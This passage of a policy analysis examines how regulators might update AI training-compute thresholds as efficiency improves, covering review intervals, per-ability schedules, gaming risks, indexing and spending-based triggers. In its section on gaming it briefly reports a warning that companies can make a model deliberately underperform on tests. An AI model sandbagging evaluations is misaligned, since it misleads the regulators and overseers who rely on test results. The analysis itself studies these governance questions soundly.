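| 10× | 59 months | 25 months | 12 months | 9 months |

The value of k is a policy choice, but measurement error limits how small it can usefully be. Erben and colleagues report that the two usual ways of estimating training compute, from chip time and from model size and data, can differ by up to a factor of two. A change smaller than that could matter less than a developer's choice of method. A k of 10 would let developers reach the ability with a tenth of the threshold compute before anyone revised the threshold. A k of 3 is a reasonable compromise, though no evidence about risk supports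 that value in particular.

A regulator can also allow for expected progress when setting a threshold. If methods improve 3× a year and reviews are annual, a threshold set at a third of the compute a capability requires today never becomes too high between reviews, but it starts three times too low. A threshold that starts 1.7 times too low ends the year 1.7 times too high, so the error never exceeds 1.7×.

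Erben and colleagues apply the same idea to a threshold that rises. They would raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP and then increase it as the largest training runs grow, so that it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Because those runs grow four- to fivefold a year, a six-month review period means setting the threshold for about twice today's compute. In the formula, *a* is then the growth of the largest runs, and a *k* of 3 gives an interval of eight to ten months. Separate schedules for mathematics or biology would serve no purpose here, because the largest run is the same size whatever the model can do. They matter only if the threshold is meant to fall as a given ability takes less compute to reach.

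### Whether official procedures are fast enough

The EU's Parliament and Council have three months, extendable to six, to object to a new threshold. With a k of 3 and progress of 3× a year, that period takes up a quarter to a half of the time between changes. At 10× a year it takes up at least half and possibly all of that time, and at 20× the six-month period is longer than the time between changes.

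The Commission has deliberated for longer than that. In July 2025, when it was preparing to brief governments on an update, MLex reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Sixteen months later the threshold was still 10^25, and even the 12-month interval for efficiency gains of 3× a year had passed.

California's annual recommendations, which start in 2027, match the 12-month update interval for capabilities whose compute requirements fall threefold a year. But the legislature still has to act on them. If a bill took a year to pass, the compute requirement would fall another threefold before the new threshold applied, even if the recommendation had been exactly right.

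*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, suggests that Congress could speed up updates in the United States by authorising an agency to issue a new threshold before taking public comments. It also cites a survey which found that federal agencies were more likely to carry out periodic reviews when the law set a clear interval. That is a reason to prefer a fixed review date, even a distant one, to the AI Act's "when necessary".

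Heim and Koessler want regulators to check at least every couple of months whether a threshold needs updating, while Erben and colleagues suggest formal reviews twice a year. In two months, a compute requirement falls by only 1.2× if efficiency improves 3× a year, or 1.5× if it improves 10× a year, which hardly justifies a new threshold. Checks that frequent are useful mainly for noticing a breakthrough. In six months, the requirement falls by 1.7× and 3.2× respectively, so a twice-yearly review suits a k of 3 even at the faster rate.

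Frequent changes also make planning harder for developers. A training run typically takes two to six months, and a threshold that dropped halfway through could cover a model whose developer had planned to stay below it. Erben and colleagues therefore want regulators to publish a non-binding range of expected future thresholds and to make sudden changes only in emergencies.

### Two abilities with different rates

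Suppose, for illustration, two dangerous abilities each require 10^25 FLOP today, and the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year for one and 10 for the other. A single schedule could use the geometric mean of the two rates, √(3 × 10), or about 5.5× a year.

| Time | Slower ability (3×) | Faster ability (10×) | Single schedule (5.5×) | Error in each direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | none |
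| 1 year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^24 | 1.8× |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.3× |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 10^22 | 6.1 × 10^22 | 6.1× |

After two years, the single threshold is too low by a factor of 3.3 for the ability with slower efficiency progress and too high by the same factor for the faster one. If errors up to a factor of k = 3 are acceptable, the threshold stays acceptable for about 22 months.

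That error is small next to the uncertainty in the general rate. Anson Ho's best guess is that the training compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. After two years, a threshold that started at 10^25 FLOP should be 10^23 at his central rate, but 2.5 × 10^24 at the low end of the interval and 4 × 10^21 at the high end. A regulator who followed the best guess could set the threshold 25 times too high or too low. The estimates Barnett cites, from 3× to 60× a year, leave the correct threshold after two years uncertain by a factor of 400.

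Combining two subjects in one schedule would cause an error as large as Ho's uncertainty only if their rates of progress differed greatly. A single schedule set at the geometric mean of the two rates would be off by a factor of r^(t/2) after t years, where r is the ratio of the faster rate to the slower. To match Ho's uncertainty, r would have to be 25, as it would be if one subject improved 2× a year and the other 50×. The best comparison of costs in mathematics and science gave a ratio of 2.2, and even that could be chance. Separate schedules would also be subject to the general uncertainty, since estimates for each subject rely on many of the same models and compute figures.

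One argument for separate schedules still holds. An error in the general rate could make a single threshold too high or too low, while a known difference between subjects would make it wrong in the same direction every time for a given subject. If researchers established such a difference, a regulator would have no reason to ignore it, but they haven't yet done so for training compute.

### The lowest threshold binds

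A general-purpose model gets its biology, coding and mathematics from the same training run. Suppose a law sets a threshold for each dangerous ability, T₁, T₂ and so on, and crossing any of them triggers the same duties. A model with training compute C is then covered whenever

C > min(T₁, T₂, …)

Only the lowest threshold has any effect. In the two-ability example, both thresholds start at the same level, but the one for the faster-improving ability immediately becomes lower. After two years, the law covers every general-purpose model above 10^23 FLOP, and it would cover the same models without the threshold for the slower-improving ability.

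A regulator who wants to catch both abilities with one general threshold therefore has to lower it at the faster rate, not at the average of the two. The threshold will then cover many models that lack the ability with the slower rate. A threshold lowered to 10^23 FLOP would also apply to models trained years earlier with worse methods, which may have neither ability. Erben and colleagues note that lowering a threshold could require an extra condition, such as the date of development, to exclude these older models. They would lower it only as a last resort, when other forms of oversight had failed to deal with the spread of an ability.

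Separate thresholds matter if each one triggers a different duty. Suppose a model above the first threshold needs a test for help with cyber attacks, and one above the second needs a test for help with pathogens. If the compute needed for the cyber ability falls faster, then after two years a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP needs only the cyber test. The single averaged threshold of 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP would require both tests for that model and neither for one trained with 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which could already have the cyber ability. How much this matters depends on the cost of an unnecessary test. If a regulator already tests every covered model for all dangers at once, separate thresholds save very little.

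Specialised models are the other exception. A model trained only on protein sequences does not gain cyber skills, so a biology threshold can apply to it without affecting general-purpose models.

### A different level or a different rate

President Biden's executive order set the compute threshold for biological models at one-thousandth of the general threshold, but did not set a separate rate of change for it. If both had fallen 3× a year, the ratio between them would have stayed the same. A lower starting threshold is justified if a field's models become dangerous with less compute, but a faster schedule also requires that the compute they need is falling more quickly, which is a separate claim and harder to support.

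Researchers can justify a lower compute threshold with data from a single date. For example, Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that specialised biological tools generally take about 100 times less compute to train than general-purpose models. To justify updating a threshold faster, researchers would need data on several equally capable tools from different years, including the compute used to train each.

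An error in a threshold's starting level can matter more than an error in how fast it falls. AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, so a threshold that started at 10^23 and fell 3× a year would need more than six years to reach it. To cover models like AlphaFold, regulators would have to start much lower, because a faster schedule would correct the starting level only indirectly.

An ability that requires more compute than another today may also come to require less, if its requirement falls faster. Suppose one ability requires 10^25 FLOP today and another requires 10^26, and these requirements fall by factors of 3 and 10 per year, respectively. The second requirement drops below the first after about 23 months. A regulator that looked only at today's levels would monitor the first ability and could miss this change.

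### The case for separate schedules

Biology provides the best argument. Heim and Koessler would first ask whether a field's models reliably improve with compute, and then how many developers a threshold would cover. Judging by the protein models, more compute does not reliably improve specialised biological tools, and so many groups can afford the compute that a threshold may be impractical. Heim and Koessler are more open to a threshold for language models that focus on biology, though they find little evidence there either.

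Small specialised models can still be dangerous. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes MegaSyn, a program for designing drug molecules. When researchers reversed its goal to search for the most toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. They included known chemical agents and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. A schedule based on language models would not be useful for such a program, but the example supports separate rules for specialised tools more than a separate compute schedule.

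The uneven gains from reasoning training are another argument for separate schedules, partly because they depend on how long a model thinks when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds base duties on training compute and none base them on inference. If longer thinking helps most with one dangerous ability, a law could account for this by setting a lower training threshold for that ability. These gains might come only once, though, in which case lowering the threshold once would be enough.

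### Disputes, gaming and thin data

Each separate schedule needs a rule for which models it covers. The executive order's lower threshold applied to models trained "using primarily biological sequence data". *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* warns that officials may struggle to verify how much of this data a developer used, and that it is unclear how much should bring a model trained on mixed data into scope.

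A developer could exploit such a rule. Suppose "primarily" means more than half of the training tokens. A model with 10 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens of biological data takes 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train, just above the order's biological threshold. If the developer adds slightly more than 2 trillion tokens of ordinary text, training compute roughly doubles, to about 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but the general threshold of 10^26 applies instead. The training data still includes all the same biological data, but the compute is less than 1/400 of the threshold.

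Lowering the thresholds at different rates would make relabelling more attractive every year. If the biological threshold fell 10× a year and the general one 3×, the gap would grow from a thousandfold to about 11,000-fold in two years. If both fell at the same rate, the gap would stay at a thousandfold.

Developers could also influence the measured rates. Heim and Koessler warn that companies can choose which tests to report or make a model deliberately underperform on them. Small developers benefit if poor results from small models keep a subject's threshold high. A schedule that combines many subjects is harder to manipulate through one test, though still possible to manipulate. Erben and colleagues expect strategic disclosure under any method of updating.

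The data are too thin in any case to estimate a separate rate for each subject. Even with all subjects combined, Ho and colleagues had too few models to study how efficiency gains vary with scale, and splitting the scores by subject would add no new training runs. Erben and colleagues suggest that enforcement authorities could fund targeted ablation studies, but these would probably improve the estimate of the general rate before they improved estimates for individual subjects.

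Sparse data are especially harmful when the lowest threshold binds, because the regulator then follows whichever subject seems to improve fastest. Suppose five subjects all improve 10× a year, and researchers estimate each rate independently with as much uncertainty as Ho gives for the general rate. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, the highest of the five estimates will typically be about 43× a year, more than four times the true rate. After one year, the regulator would set the threshold about four times too low, even though all five subjects improved at the same rate.

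### Indexing to a base year

Some researchers would write the efficiency rate into the threshold itself. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes proposals for a limit such as 10^25 FLOP of "2023-level effective compute", adjusted each year in the way that governments adjust payments for inflation. If I(t) is the efficiency of current methods relative to the base year, the threshold in ordinary FLOP is

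T(t) = T₀ / I(t)

With an official index, the regulator would not have to argue about each change, but according to the article, there is no agreed way to calculate one. Heim and Koessler imagine that a standard set of benchmarks could one day make effective compute the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. For now, they advise regulators not to use effective compute, partly because the result depends on how testers prompt a model.

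An index also doesn't avoid the question of how to treat different abilities, because someone has to choose their weights. If the faster of the two abilities gets a quarter of the weight, the index rises about 4× a year and the threshold after two years is 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP. If it gets three-quarters, the index rises 7.4× a year and the threshold is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The choice of weights changes the threshold by a factor of 3.3, and few people outside the agency that maintains the index would notice.

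### Review after a low-compute success

An event, rather than a date, can trigger a review. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for pausing large training runs worldwide, in which an expert panel would regularly revise the compute limit. To help the panel set the limit, the paper suggests adjusting it when a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than any earlier model.

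The tolerated error k can make this a definite rule, with a review opening when a model trained with less than T / k passes the test. If the EU had set k at 3 and used GPT-4's ability as the reference, any model at least as capable and trained with less than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP would have triggered a review. Kimi K2, trained with an estimated 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, scored well above GPT-4 on Epoch AI's combined index, so the review would have begun by July 2025.

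This method handles uneven progress across capabilities without a separate rate for each. A regulator can keep separate tests for cyber attacks and biology, and the capability that improves faster will trigger its test sooner. Each trigger also gives the regulator a dated compute figure for that capability, so after several years the regulator would have the data that researchers now lack.

Using capability tests to decide when to update the threshold requires information about models below it, whose developers may have no duty to report anything. Government institutes can test open-weight models but still need to know their training compute. One wrong estimate could set off a false alarm, so the regulator should confirm the figure or wait for a second model. The test result may also come too late, since an open-weight model that passes a test for a dangerous ability has already made that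 ability available to others. Al Ramiah and colleagues want a substantial safety margin until tests improve. They don't want tests to replace the compute limit, because nobody can design a test for a danger they haven't thought of.

### Company spending and other triggers

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that even regular, expert updates can't keep a compute threshold useful if training compute keeps getting worse as a guide to ability. Their example is OpenAI's o3-mini, a small reasoning model that probably took less than 10^26 FLOP to train and matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months later. The law they propose for large developers would instead apply to companies whose annual spending on AI research and development, or on compute, exceeds a set amount.

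No update schedule can settle how to treat a model whose design came from a covered model. Suppose a company uses a covered model to discover a much more efficient design, then trains a new model with that design below the threshold. Under a compute rule, regulators have to decide whether the new model counts, and whether it still counts if human researchers contributed half of the idea. A rule that applies to companies covers both models because the same company made them.

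Their approach requires company accounts and a definition of AI research spending, but no efficiency rate. It also removes the choice between schedules, since it covers all of a company's work on any subject. They estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems. The rule would not cover a specialist developer of biological tools with a modest budget, so it works better alongside a biological threshold than in place of one.

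*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, a study for the Commission's research service, proposes another alternative, a way to measure how widely people use a model. This measure suits harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users, but not an ability that one malicious person could misuse. Another study in the same series, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, combines tests of ability with tests of safety, though it describes the safety tests as still in development.

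| Method | Who proposes or describes it | Data it needs | Does it need a rate for each subject? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review twice a year, with continuous expert assessment | Erben and colleagues | Number of models covered, recent gains in ability, evidence on efficiency | No | Formal procedures may be too slow |
| Index to a base year | *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, with reservations | Agreed tests and an efficiency index | Not directly, but the weights have the same effect | No agreed way to calculate it |
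| Adjustment when a low-compute model does well on tests | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Compute figures and test results for models below the threshold | No | May come after the ability has spread |
| Company spending | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Company accounts and a definition of AI research spending | No | Misses small and specialised developers |
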